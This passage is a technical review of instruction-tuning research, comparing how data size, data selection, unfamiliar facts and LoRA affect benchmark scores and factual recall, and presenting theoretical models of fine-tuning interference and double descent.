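| Long answers only | 42.66 | 60.95 | 47.29 | 22.54 | 39.87 |
| Long answers plus 0.4% curated data | 43.04 | 61.61 | 45.78 | 22.53 | 42.23 |

Doubling the data left the average score almost unchanged, but maths fell by 4.92 percentage points, about a sixth of its earlier score. Akter and colleagues suggest that noisy or shallow examples diluted the useful ones. That doesn't quite fit their description of the added data as similar in quality and diversity to the original. If the data was similar, adding more of it may have hurt maths even though average quality stayed the same. However, science improved by almost as much as maths declined, and ruling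 out chance would require a second pair of training runs.

Adding a small amount of curated data raised the average score by only 0.38 points, which is too little to show that it helped, and the science score fell by 1.51 points. Stronger evidence that quality matters comes from comparing the mixed set with the long answers, which more than doubled the maths score but lowered the instruction-following score by almost 18 points.

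More data clearly helped another model in the same study. Akter and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning data for a model that had seen no reasoning data in pretraining, and its average score rose to 34.01, from 26.62 or 29.92 depending on the baseline.

### Selection from very large pools

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether good selection methods help even more when the pool is huge and varied, as the harm from weak examples would suggest. They drew on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT. They used six methods to pick 10,000 examples, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them, and compared the results with those from five random draws of the same size.

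Most methods scored within the range of the random draws, and some fell below it. None was significantly better than random selection. The significance test was probably too weak to detect a modest gain, because it appears to pool scores from very different benchmarks. But the average scores also show no consistent advantage. Some methods had obvious biases. For example, one meant to find difficult instructions picked very short ones, averaging 42 tokens on OpenHermes.

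Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality in such pools. When they grouped similar examples and chose high-scoring ones from every group, most quality-based methods improved, though some got slightly worse. A random sample already keeps the pool's diversity, which helps explain why it is hard to outperform.

Selecting by length was again an exception. Choosing long examples from each group gave Llama-3-8B average scores of 56.23 with OpenHermes data and 55.51 with WildChat data, better than every random draw of 10,000 examples. These were benchmark scores, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the improvement. Qwen2-7B did not improve with the same rule.

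Ivison and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about most methods but found one that worked. They compared seven selection methods at two pool sizes, and four did worse when selecting 10,000 examples from the full pool of 5.8 million than from the smaller subsample. A larger pool probably contains more odd examples that a flawed score ranks highly.

RDS+ uses the base model's internal representations to find training examples similar to sample questions from the target tasks. With 326,000 examples, it averaged 50.9 over seven tests, compared with 44.5 for a random sample of the same size and 47.5 for a random sample balanced across sources. Training on all 5.8 million examples only matched the RDS+ selection, and training on more than a million examples chosen by RDS+ beat training on the full pool.

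The best size on this ranked list was above a million examples, whereas Yang and colleagues found a peak at 7,800. Both numbers depend on the pool of examples and how it was ranked, so neither is a general optimum for instruction tuning.

### Which declines remain in random samples

Several of these studies also report results for both a random sample and the full pool it came from. A negative change in the table means that the model did worse with more data of the same average quality.

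| Study and pool | Base model | Score | Random sample | Full pool | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 benchmarks | 40.52 (7,800 examples) | 37.95 | −2.57 |
| Chen and colleagues, Alpaca | LLaMA-7B | 4 benchmarks | 26.6 (9,229) | 27.9 | +1.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, Alpaca | LLaMA-13B | 4 benchmarks | 33.1 (9,229) | 34.0 | +1.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Alpaca | Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench | 3.74 (1,000) | 3.74 | 0.00 |
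| Xia and colleagues, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B | 5 benchmarks | 53.0 (10,000) | 57.2 | +4.2 |
| Xia and colleagues, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B | 5 benchmarks | 58.1 (10,000) | 59.7 | +1.6 |
| Xia and colleagues, WildChat | Llama-3-8B | 5 benchmarks | 53.4 (10,000) | 54.6 | +1.2 |
| Xia and colleagues, WildChat | Qwen2-7B | 5 benchmarks | 59.2 (10,000) | 61.7 | +2.5 |

Only the average for Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca fell. The figures from Xia and colleagues are the most reliable, because each random score is a mean of five draws, and in all four cases the full pool beat every draw. The AlpaGasus subset's advantage over all of Alpaca came from selection, since a random subset of the same size did not beat the full dataset by more than 0.01 points on any of the four benchmarks. Similarly, in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), models trained on random subsets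 of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the model trained on the full dataset.

Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. It scored 51.40 on MMLU with the random sample and 43.26 with all of Alpaca, a difference far larger than the noise from the choice of questions. LLaMA-7B improved from 36.93 to 40.86 with the same change. Llama-3.1-8B may have declined because, as the newer model, it had more knowledge to lose and less to learn from Alpaca's responses, which an older OpenAI model wrote.

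Individual tests can also fall while the average rises. The clearest case is in the GSM8K maths scores that Xia and colleagues report for random draws from OpenHermes:

| Base model | No fine-tuning | 10,000 examples | 50,000 examples | Full pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 72.4 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.1 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 73.2 |

Qwen2-7B scored lower after fine-tuning on any of the five samples of 50,000 examples than on any of the five samples of 10,000. The gap of two points is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with roughly twenty combinations of model, pool and test in which such a gap could have appeared. The decline did not recur with WildChat. It reversed only a fifth of the gain from fine-tuning, and the same examples kept improving Llama-3-8B, which had started much weaker at maths.

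Although these comparisons held quality fixed, the models trained for longer on the larger datasets. Qwen2-7B received about 1,170 updates on the draws of 50,000 examples and about 230 on the draws of 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B received nearly seven times as many updates on all of Alpaca as on the random 15%. Longer training could therefore explain either decline.

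## Loss of factual recall as fine-tuning data grows

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on MMLU after training on all of Alpaca than after training on a random 15% of it, so the larger dataset may have made the model worse at recalling facts from pretraining. Closed-book questions test this more directly, because the model has to give a single fact, such as the country a town is in, without any text to consult.

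In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base versions of LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 and 70 billion) on such questions. The LLaMA-3 models did best with only 240 examples. With more examples, accuracy fell by an amount that depended on whether the base model already knew the facts in the training set.

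### The peak at 240 examples

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of facts from Wikipedia on 24 topics. Ye and colleagues trained on ten topics about places, then tested on other questions from those ten and, separately, on questions from the remaining 14.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well each base model knew each fact. They wrote 21 unfinished sentences per topic, such as "Painblanc is located in", and had the model complete each one ten times with some randomness. A fact's mastery level is the share of those 210 completions that contain the right answer. They sorted the facts into five groups, from those the model never got right to those it got right more than three quarters of the time.

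They then drew random training sets from one group at a time and trained for one epoch with batches of 8. The score is the average accuracy over the five mastery groups of test questions. These are the results for the LLaMA-3-8B models that they went on to analyse:

| Base model's success on the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never right (unknown) | 55.33 | 44.96 | −10.37 |
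| Up to 25% | 57.96 | 52.43 | −5.53 |
| 25% to 50% | 59.32 | 58.80 | −0.52 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.12 | 57.70 | −1.42 |
| Over 75% | 53.97 | 55.22 | +1.25 |

With unknown facts, the average score over repeated draws fell 8.86 points, to 45.47. Scores varied by about one point between draws, so this fall is real. It is among the best-established reversals in instruction tuning because both training sets are random samples of the same group of facts. The changes in the bottom three rows are too small to separate from noise, and the last is a gain. Ye and colleagues say that 240 examples are best whatever the training data, though 1,920 did almost as well for facts the model already half knew. When they trained on all the facts in a group (at least 7,436 examples for LLaMA-3-8B), accuracy was close to its lowest for every group.

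Another reported decline, of 13.69 points, comes from comparing 1,920 unknown facts with 240 facts from the 25% to 50% group, so it reflects both the larger set and the less familiar facts.

The LLaMA-2 models also declined after a peak, but the size at which they peaked varied with the model and the training settings, so the figure of 240 examples doesn't generalize. At a batch size of 8, 240 examples give 30 updates and 1,920 examples give 240 updates. The larger set therefore also meant eight times as much training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. The questions are also narrow, with answers of a few words in a fixed format. A model can learn this format from very few examples, but it has much more to learn from a general chat dataset.

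### Which facts the model loses

The next table gives the scores of the LLaMA-3-8B models trained on 1,920 examples. Each row is a training group, and each column is a group of test questions, sorted by how well the base model recalled the answers.

| Training facts | Unknown | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | 1.75 | 16.07 | 55.03 | 71.06 | 83.46 | 45.47 |
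| Up to 25% | 0.98 | 40.12 | 63.93 | 74.19 | 84.22 | 52.69 |
| 25–50% | 0.78 | 36.56 | 75.61 | 83.98 | 90.71 | 57.53 |
| 50–75% | 0.64 | 27.20 | 70.33 | 85.90 | 91.66 | 55.15 |
| Over 75% | 0.64 | 24.26 | 68.28 | 83.29 | 93.19 | 53.93 |

On the facts it had known best, the model scored 93.19% after training on other facts it knew well and 83.46% after training on facts it didn't know. The test has 915 such questions, so the difference is about 89 correct answers. The gap was wider for LLaMA-3-70B, which scored 89.83% and 72.08%, so a larger model doesn't necessarily forget less.

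Training on unknown facts hardly helped the model with other unknown facts, as expected, since learning where one village is doesn't help it locate another. The model also failed to learn most of the facts it was trained on, answering only 16.56% of the 1,920 unknown facts after one pass through them.

A model trained only on well-known facts scored 24.26% on facts that the base model rarely got right, compared with 40.12% for a model trained on facts of that kind. Training only on easy recall may not teach a model to retrieve facts it has stored less firmly. The average understates this weakness because it counts all five groups equally, although the rarely right group has four times as many test questions as the best-known group. If every question counted equally, training on the rarely right facts would beat training on the best-known ones by about 42% to 39%.

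The damage was smaller on the 14 topics left out of training, where increasing the number of unknown facts from 240 to 1,920 lowered the score from 52.37 to 49.40.

### How far the predictions move

To see what changes inside the models, Ye and colleagues first compared the predictions of each fine-tuned model with those of its base model. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The procedure has four steps:

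1. Choose test facts that the base model knew well, and for each topic the unfinished sentence it completed best.
2. Find the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model rates most likely to start the answer, and look up the base model's ratings of the same ten.
3. Rescale each set of ratings into probabilities that add up to 1. Call them p for the fine-tuned model and q for the base model.
4. Calculate KL = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ).

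The comparison uses only ten tokens because base models often predict a filler word such as "the" next, which would otherwise dominate the result. Suppose only two tokens matter, and the base model gives "Italy" 0.8 and "Greece" 0.2. If the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.22. The divergence is zero if both models give the same probabilities.

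The divergence was high after 60 examples, lower after 240, and then rose again, most steeply for the two least familiar groups of training facts. Ye and colleagues attribute the high starting value to unstable training on too little data. This is plausible, since 60 examples give only seven or eight updates, and the model may not yet have learned to answer directly.

They also found that accuracy fell where divergence rose, and concluded that large shifts damage knowledge. But this correlation is partly inevitable, because a fine-tuned model can't start getting facts wrong that the base model gets right without moving away from the base model's probabilities. The measurement therefore shows when the models drift and which training facts make them drift most, but not that the drift causes the loss.

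### Putting weights back

The second test intervenes on the model, which makes it better evidence. Ye and colleagues calculated how much each weight had changed in relation to its original size:

relative change = |new value − old value| ÷ |old value|

They ranked the weights by this number, restored the most changed ones to their pretrained values, and retested the model without further training. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B after 1,920 examples. The second column gives the share of all relative change that the restoration undoes.

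| Weights restored | Change undone | Unknown | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 44.96 | 52.43 | 58.80 | 57.70 | 55.22 |
| 1% | 71% | 46.73 | 53.72 | 59.85 | 58.68 | 55.88 |
| 5% | 82% | 49.85 | 55.96 | 61.10 | 59.65 | 57.34 |
| 20% | 92% | 54.81 | 58.33 | 62.21 | 58.93 | 58.66 |
| 40% | 96–97% | 55.44 | 22.06 | 59.97 | 6.92 | 56.50 |
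| 60% | 99% | 1.48 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Restoring a fifth of the weights improved all five models, and the one trained on unknown facts gained almost ten points. This is good evidence that some of the changes from fine-tuning were harmful, and that the facts could still be recovered from the rest of the network.

Ye and colleagues summarise the result by saying that up to 90% of parameter updates don't contribute to knowledge. This figure is a share of total relative change, not of weights, training steps or examples. Relative change gives great importance to weights near zero. A weight that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 has a relative change of 0.2, although it moved fifty times as far. About a fifth of the weights account for over 90% of the total, and the model can do without those changes. It does need some of the remaining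 changes, and restoring 60% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning ruined every model.

The collapse at 60% probably happens because the model stops answering questions in the format it had just learned, not because it loses facts. Restoring every weight would give back the base model, which could complete sentences about these facts.

Restoration also changes the comparison between dataset sizes. The best score in each series rises from 60.40 with 240 examples to 62.21 with 1,920 for models trained on facts from the 25% to 50% group, and from 54.69 to 58.66 for the best-known group. So these models had learned something useful from the larger sets, but the harmful changes had hidden it. With unknown facts, the smaller set still gives the higher score, 59.77 to 55.44. These best scores are slightly inflated, because the same test questions were used to choose the proportion to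 restore and to measure the result.

The benefit extended beyond factual questions. In a model trained on GSM8K maths problems, restoring 10% of the weights raised accuracy from 57.69% to 59.60%, though summaries of news articles hardly changed.

### Unknown facts and longer training

An earlier study held the number of examples fixed, so its results can separate the effect of facts unknown to the model from the effect of dataset size. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on 6,142 questions from EntityQuestions. They varied the share of unknown facts from 0% to 100% and trained for up to 50 epochs.

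A fact counted as unknown if the model never answered correctly in 170 tries, with 17 answers to each of ten prompts. Each prompt included four worked examples. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was always correct. Two other categories lay in between.

The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new test questions was highest after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known training facts and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. But if training continued until the model had learned all the training facts, accuracy was lower with the unknown facts included than with them removed, and the gap grew with their share of the data.

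Gekhman and colleagues summarised this with a formula fitted to all their runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer in training, each divided by the size of the whole training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variance in accuracy. When half of the training set is unknown, learning that whole half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for this mixture fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the last.

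When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% at the end of training. When it contained only highly known facts, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.4%. Accuracy also dropped by up to six points on kinds of question that were not in the training set, compared with up to 14 points on kinds that were.

This seems to conflict with the results of Ye and colleagues, whose models got worse in a single epoch after learning only a sixth of the unknown facts. The results differ partly because those models saw no known facts. Gekhman and colleagues' unknown-only model also did worse than their others when training stopped early, scoring 37.5% overall against 43.6% for the best single category. Batch size also differed. One epoch on 1,920 examples in batches of 8 takes 240 updates, the same number as five epochs on 6,142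 examples in batches of 128.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer about four in ten test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. So the unfamiliar questions did no visible harm once the model no longer had to give answers it didn't know.

### Why a larger sample carries more new facts

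About 36% of the facts in the pool were unknown to PaLM 2-S. A random sample of 240 would contain about 86 unknown facts, and a sample of 1,920 about 691. The average quality of the examples is the same, but the larger set trains the model on eight times as many new facts.

Whether that matters depends on whether the harm comes from the share of unknown facts or from their number. The formula above uses shares, which don't change as a random sample grows. But the training sets were all the same size, so share and number always rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

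In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the basic finding on newer models, then varied the number of training facts. After training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 15 points from its peak on other facts it had known. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same mix, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

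They then invented between 1,000 and 1,000,000 places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of them. With the name-like places, accuracy on real places fell from its peak by 10 points at 10,000 invented places and by 39 points at a million. With the identifiers, accuracy on real places never fell by more than 4 points.

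The number of new facts matters only when they resemble what the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to interference between similar entries in the model's memory. The identifiers also control for longer training, since both sets had the same number of facts at each size. Most real training data is more like the Bergadena facts than the identifiers, because new facts usually concern people and places with ordinary names.

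None of these studies fully establishes that the model has forgotten the facts it now gets wrong. Gekhman and colleagues say it may have forgotten them, or may still hold them but fail to produce them. The restoration results favour the second explanation for at least some facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 study of the same problem, reports further evidence for it. Adding a small number of known facts late in training reduces wrong answers, and so few examples could hardly re-teach all the other facts.

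### Facts in longer answers

The responses in ordinary instruction datasets contain many claims that the base model may not know, even though these datasets seldom consist of one-line facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on related facts that it had known before training. Accuracy ended at 79.5%, 7.4 points below the highest level reached by any of their training methods. This was only about 2.5 points below the base model, so much of the apparent loss came from an early gain that disappeared.

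In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split real chat responses into separate claims and tested the base model, Qwen3-4B, on each. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and number of examples. The base model could recall all of the factual claims in one set, half in another and none in the third. After fine-tuning, they asked each model for short biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

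| Known claims in training | Claims supported | Supported claims in total | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on known claims made the answers more accurate, but the model also refused to write biographies of 214 of the 500 people. An ordinary fine-tuned model invents things about most of those people, so the remaining biographies were easier. Results were nearly the same whether half of the training claims were unknown or none were, which doesn't fit a simple rule that every unknown claim does equal harm.

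Dataset size had no clear effect here. When Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on the far larger Tülu 3 mixture, 34.4% of its biographical claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary training on about 3,500 examples. On a broader set of subjects, the larger mixture did slightly better, at 79.1% compared with 76.6%. The two datasets differ in much besides size, but neither result shows the steep decline seen with short questions.

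The style of the training responses can also lead a model to state things it doesn't know. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-2-7B trained on LIMA's long answers often began its own answers correctly, then invented details to fill out the length. When they trained it on the same 1,000 responses shortened by GPT-4, the model was more factual and helpful, though its answers had less depth.

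Researchers traced many invented phrases to the training data. Asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model drew on training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Expert raters judged that 87% of 1,000 invented phrases came from examples about similar concepts. The raters were judging resemblance, and similarity was only moderate on an automatic measure, but borrowing from similar examples is another way training can displace what a model already knew.

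### Whether LoRA prevents the loss

The 87% figure is for full fine-tuning, compared with 13.9% for LoRA. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that LoRA leaves pretrained knowledge largely intact while full fine-tuning degrades it. They compared each token in the fine-tuned models' answers with what the base model would have predicted at that point. The LoRA models mostly chose tokens that the base model would also have chosen, except at the start of sentences, and this hardly changed as the dataset grew. Full fine-tuning changed the predictions much more, and did so throughout the sentence.

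In one comparison, GPT-4 rated LoRA models trained on 1,000 examples as more factual than fully fine-tuned models trained on 52,000 or 326,000. Because the training method also differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Among the LoRA models, going from 1,000 to 326,000 examples made no significant difference to any of GPT-4's ratings.

LoRA's stability may instead be due to the learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues used the same rate for both methods, although LoRA works best with a much higher one. Their LoRA models may have stayed close to the base model because they had barely trained.

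Later tests support this suspicion. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, a 2026 study of forgetting, full fine-tuning learned 549 new answers across four question sets and forgot 703 old ones, while LoRA learned 551 and forgot 705. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks and found accuracy on known facts close to that of full fine-tuning. When Ye and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on a random mixture of facts, LoRA scored 57.82 and full fine-tuning 58.67. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports that ordinary LoRA loses substantial earlier ability.

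The main result in LoRA's favour comes from a different setting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older model, on several classification tasks in turn. BERT lost 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, 59.5% against 64.5%, so although it forgot less, it had learned less to begin with.

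## How fitting new data can damage pretrained abilities

When Ye and colleagues restored a fine-tuned model's most changed weights to their pretrained values, the model answered more questions correctly. Fitting the new data had apparently overwritten something useful. A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen and why more data can make it worse. This mathematical model also produces double descent, but for a separate reason, and chat fine-tuning probably doesn't meet the conditions for it.

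### A transformer simple enough to solve

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) studies a purely numerical task. Each prompt gives the model n pairs (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and y is a weighted sum of them. The model has to work out the hidden weights w, which change from prompt to prompt.

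The inputs x vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A direction stands for something like a topic or skill, and its variance for how strongly it features in the data. A covariance matrix records the variance in every direction, and the setup has three of them:

- Σ₀ describes the pretraining data, which is unlimited.
- A describes the fine-tuning data, which consists of B prompts.
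- Σ = Σ₀ + Δ describes the test data, where Δ is a shift towards directions that pretraining neglected.

The transformer has one attention layer, without the usual softmax function. For each prompt, it averages the products of x and y and multiplies the result by a learned matrix V:

estimate of w = −V × (average of x × y)

In a long prompt, that average is close to the input covariance times w, so the estimate is accurate if −V is the inverse of that covariance. Pretraining gives V = −Γ₀⁻¹, where Γ₀ is close to Σ₀ when prompts are long.

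Fine-tuning then trains the model on step-by-step sequences of guesses at w. Each sequence starts at zero, and each later guess closes a fraction η of the remaining gap to w.

### Which directions fine-tuning overwrites

Javanmard and colleagues prove that gradient descent from the pretrained weights, with a suitable step size, converges to

V* = −ηΩΦ† − Γ₀⁻¹(I − ΦΦ†)

- Ω holds the true weights of the B fine-tuning prompts, one column per prompt.
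- Φ holds the average of x × y for each of those prompts.
- Φ† is the pseudoinverse of Φ, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix.
- I is the identity matrix, and ΦΦ† keeps the part of a vector that lies in directions the fine-tuning prompts cover. I − ΦΦ† keeps the rest.

The first term is a new fit in the directions that the fine-tuning data covers, and the second keeps the pretrained solution in all other directions. In the covered directions, the new fit fully replaces the pretrained solution. Once there are enough prompts, this happens even in directions where the fine-tuning data has very little variance.

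This example has two directions, very long prompts, unlimited fine-tuning data and η = 0.5. The entry of V for one direction is v. The test measures a single step, and its squared error in that direction is (1 + v × test variance)². Fine-tuning sets v to −0.5 divided by the fine-tuning variance.

| | Underrepresented direction | Well-learned direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining variance | 0.1 | 1 |
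| Test variance | 1.1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning variance | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| v before fine-tuning | −10 | −1 |
| Error before fine-tuning | (1 − 11)² = 100 | (1 − 1)² = 0 |
| v after fine-tuning | −0.91 | −5 |
| Error after fine-tuning | (1 − 1)² = 0 | (1 − 5)² = 16 |

The variances come from the paper's appendix and the caption of its simulation figure. One passage in the main text instead gives the well-learned directions a pretraining variance of 0, which would mean that pretraining never covered them.

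Fine-tuning repaired the first direction and damaged the second, though the total error still fell from 100 to 16. The damage depends on how strongly the fine-tuning data features the well-learned direction. If the data's variance there is 0, fine-tuning leaves the pretrained setting unchanged and the error in that direction stays at 0. If the variance is 0.01, the error rises to (1 − 50)², or 2,401. If it is 0.5, the new fit is also correct, so the error is 0. Fine-tuning data that features an old skill weakly can therefore do more harm than data that omits it or features it strongly.

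In this setup, the ideal fine-tuning variance is half the test variance because training teaches the model to go halfway to the answer in one step, while the test requires it to go all the way. Halving the variance compensates for this difference. Some of the interference in this model therefore comes from inputs of the wrong size, a problem with no obvious counterpart in a chat dataset.

### More prompts and longer training

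The example assumes unlimited data, so it can't show how the damage grows with the number of prompts. Javanmard and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this growth when d is large. Suppose the directions are split evenly between the two kinds, with the variances in the table, and the prompts are long enough to remove sampling noise. The average error per direction is then 50 without fine-tuning, falls to about 5.3 when B is 0.69 × d, and rises to 8 by the time B reaches d, where it stays as more prompts are added.

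An intermediate size is best because the fine-tuning data varies more in the underrepresented directions, so a small set overwrites those first. At the best size, fine-tuning has replaced about 95% of the pretrained solution in the underrepresented directions and 41% in the well-learned ones. Further prompts mostly overwrite what the model already did well. Error therefore rises even though every answer is correct and every prompt comes from the same source, and there is no second descent in which it falls again.

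The formula also assumes that training runs until the weights stop changing. In the two-direction example, the step size that Javanmard and colleagues recommend repairs the underrepresented direction in one step. The other direction moves only 3.3% of the remaining distance per step, so its error is 0.02 after one step, 1.3 after ten and 14.9 after a hundred. Stopping early would avoid nearly all the damage, even with unlimited data.

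### Double descent in least squares

Overwriting causes the fall and rise described above. Double descent has a different cause, which is easiest to see in least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear formula to data.

Suppose a formula has two weights whose correct values are both 1. The first training example has inputs (1, 0) and the answer 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest pair, (1, 0), which leaves the second weight off by 1.

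Now suppose we add an example with inputs (1, 0.01). Its label should be 1.01, but an error makes it 1.11. Only the weights (1, 11) fit both examples, so the second weight is now off by 10. It changed this much because the two examples have almost the same inputs, and a large weight is needed to turn their tiny difference into the label error. A fit like this is nearly singular, which means that the equations barely determine the weights.

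Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, shows that this happens when the number of examples n approaches the number of weights d. By then, a new example lies almost entirely in directions that earlier ones cover. If the squares of the true weights add up to 1 and the label noise has standard deviation σ, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

(1 − n/d) + σ² × n ÷ (d − n) when n is below d

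σ² × d ÷ (n − d) when n is above d

The first term is what the model hasn't yet learned, and the terms with σ² come from fitting noise. With 1,000 weights and σ = 0.1, the formula gives these errors:

| Examples | Not yet learned | From noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
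| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 examples to 990 makes the error five times as large. Past 1,000 examples, no set of weights can fit every label exactly, so the noise in different examples starts to average out. Nakkiran ran simulations with 50 trials at each size, and the errors closely matched the formula.

The location of the peak depends on the loss used in training. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) compares two losses for a linear classifier. With squared error, the peak comes at one example per weight. With logistic loss, which is closer to the loss used for language models, it comes at more than two examples per weight, and the exact number depends on the data.

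### Peaks in the simulations

Short prompts act like noise in the transformer task, even though the answers contain no errors. The average of x × y over a few hundred pairs differs by chance from its expected value, and the model fits that difference too. The fit becomes nearly singular when there are as many prompts as directions that the fine-tuning data covers.

Javanmard and colleagues simulated this with 400 directions, of which pretraining had neglected m = 200. They varied the number of prompts from 50 to 2,000 and used prompts of 400, 800 and 1,200 pairs. When the fine-tuning data covered only the 200 neglected directions, the error peaked at B = 200 prompts. When the data also had a variance of 0.01 or 0.1 in the other 200 directions, the peak moved to B = 400. In both cases, as the number of prompts grew, the error fell, rose to the peak and fell again.

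When interference was strong, the error fell a second time but stayed above its earlier minimum. Javanmard and colleagues argue for small fine-tuning sets by proving that, under their approximate formula, the best number of prompts is below d whenever the fine-tuning variance in the well-learned directions is small enough.

Longer prompts could also increase the error. A short prompt gives a noisy average, so fitting moves V less. With η = 0.5 and a fine-tuning variance of 0.01, fine-tuning on unlimited prompts would move v in the well-learned directions to about −1.7 with 400 pairs per prompt, about −4.8 with 1,200, and −50 with unlimited pairs. The damage in the simulations is therefore much milder than in the long-prompt example.

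### The GPT-2 experiment

To see whether the result holds beyond one linear layer, Javanmard and colleagues ran the same regression task on a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters. In pretraining, a fifth of the directions had a variance of 0.1 and the rest a variance of 1. The researchers fine-tuned the model for 100 updates with a batch size of 64 and averaged the results over ten runs. Test loss fell and then rose as the number of prompts increased, and also as the prompts got longer.

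If training ran for 100 updates at every dataset size, as the description suggests, longer training can't explain the rise. That makes the experiment cleaner than most size comparisons on real chat data, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism. The researchers say they generated the fine-tuning data from the low-rank shift Δ and don't mention variance in the well-learned directions. If there was none, the formula predicts a temporary peak but no lasting damage to those directions. A deep network could still suffer lasting damage there because it shares its weights across directions, but the linear formula wouldn't explain it.

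Javanmard and colleagues also compare fine-tuning with a stand-in for reinforcement learning, in which the loss depends only on the last guess in a sequence. With this loss, adding prompts kept improving the results. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs large datasets, while fine-tuning works best with small ones. They acknowledge that their stand-in leaves out the sampling of answers and the policy updates used in real reinforcement learning. The stand-in also ran for 12,000 updates, while fine-tuning ran for 100, so the loss may not explain the difference.

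### Whether chat fine-tuning could reach a peak

Double descent could explain a decline near 10,000 chat examples only if the model could just barely fit about that many, and estimates of how much language models can store put the limit far higher. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found that small GPT-style models trained from scratch on random tokens could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Double descent appeared when the information in the dataset exceeded that capacity, both with random tokens and with ordinary text.

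At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 25 billion bits. Suppose 10,000 chat responses average 300 tokens each, and the model's loss on them is 1.0, close to what Cao and colleagues measured. Each token then carries 1.44 bits, so the whole set carries about 4.3 million bits, or roughly one six-thousandth of the model's capacity.

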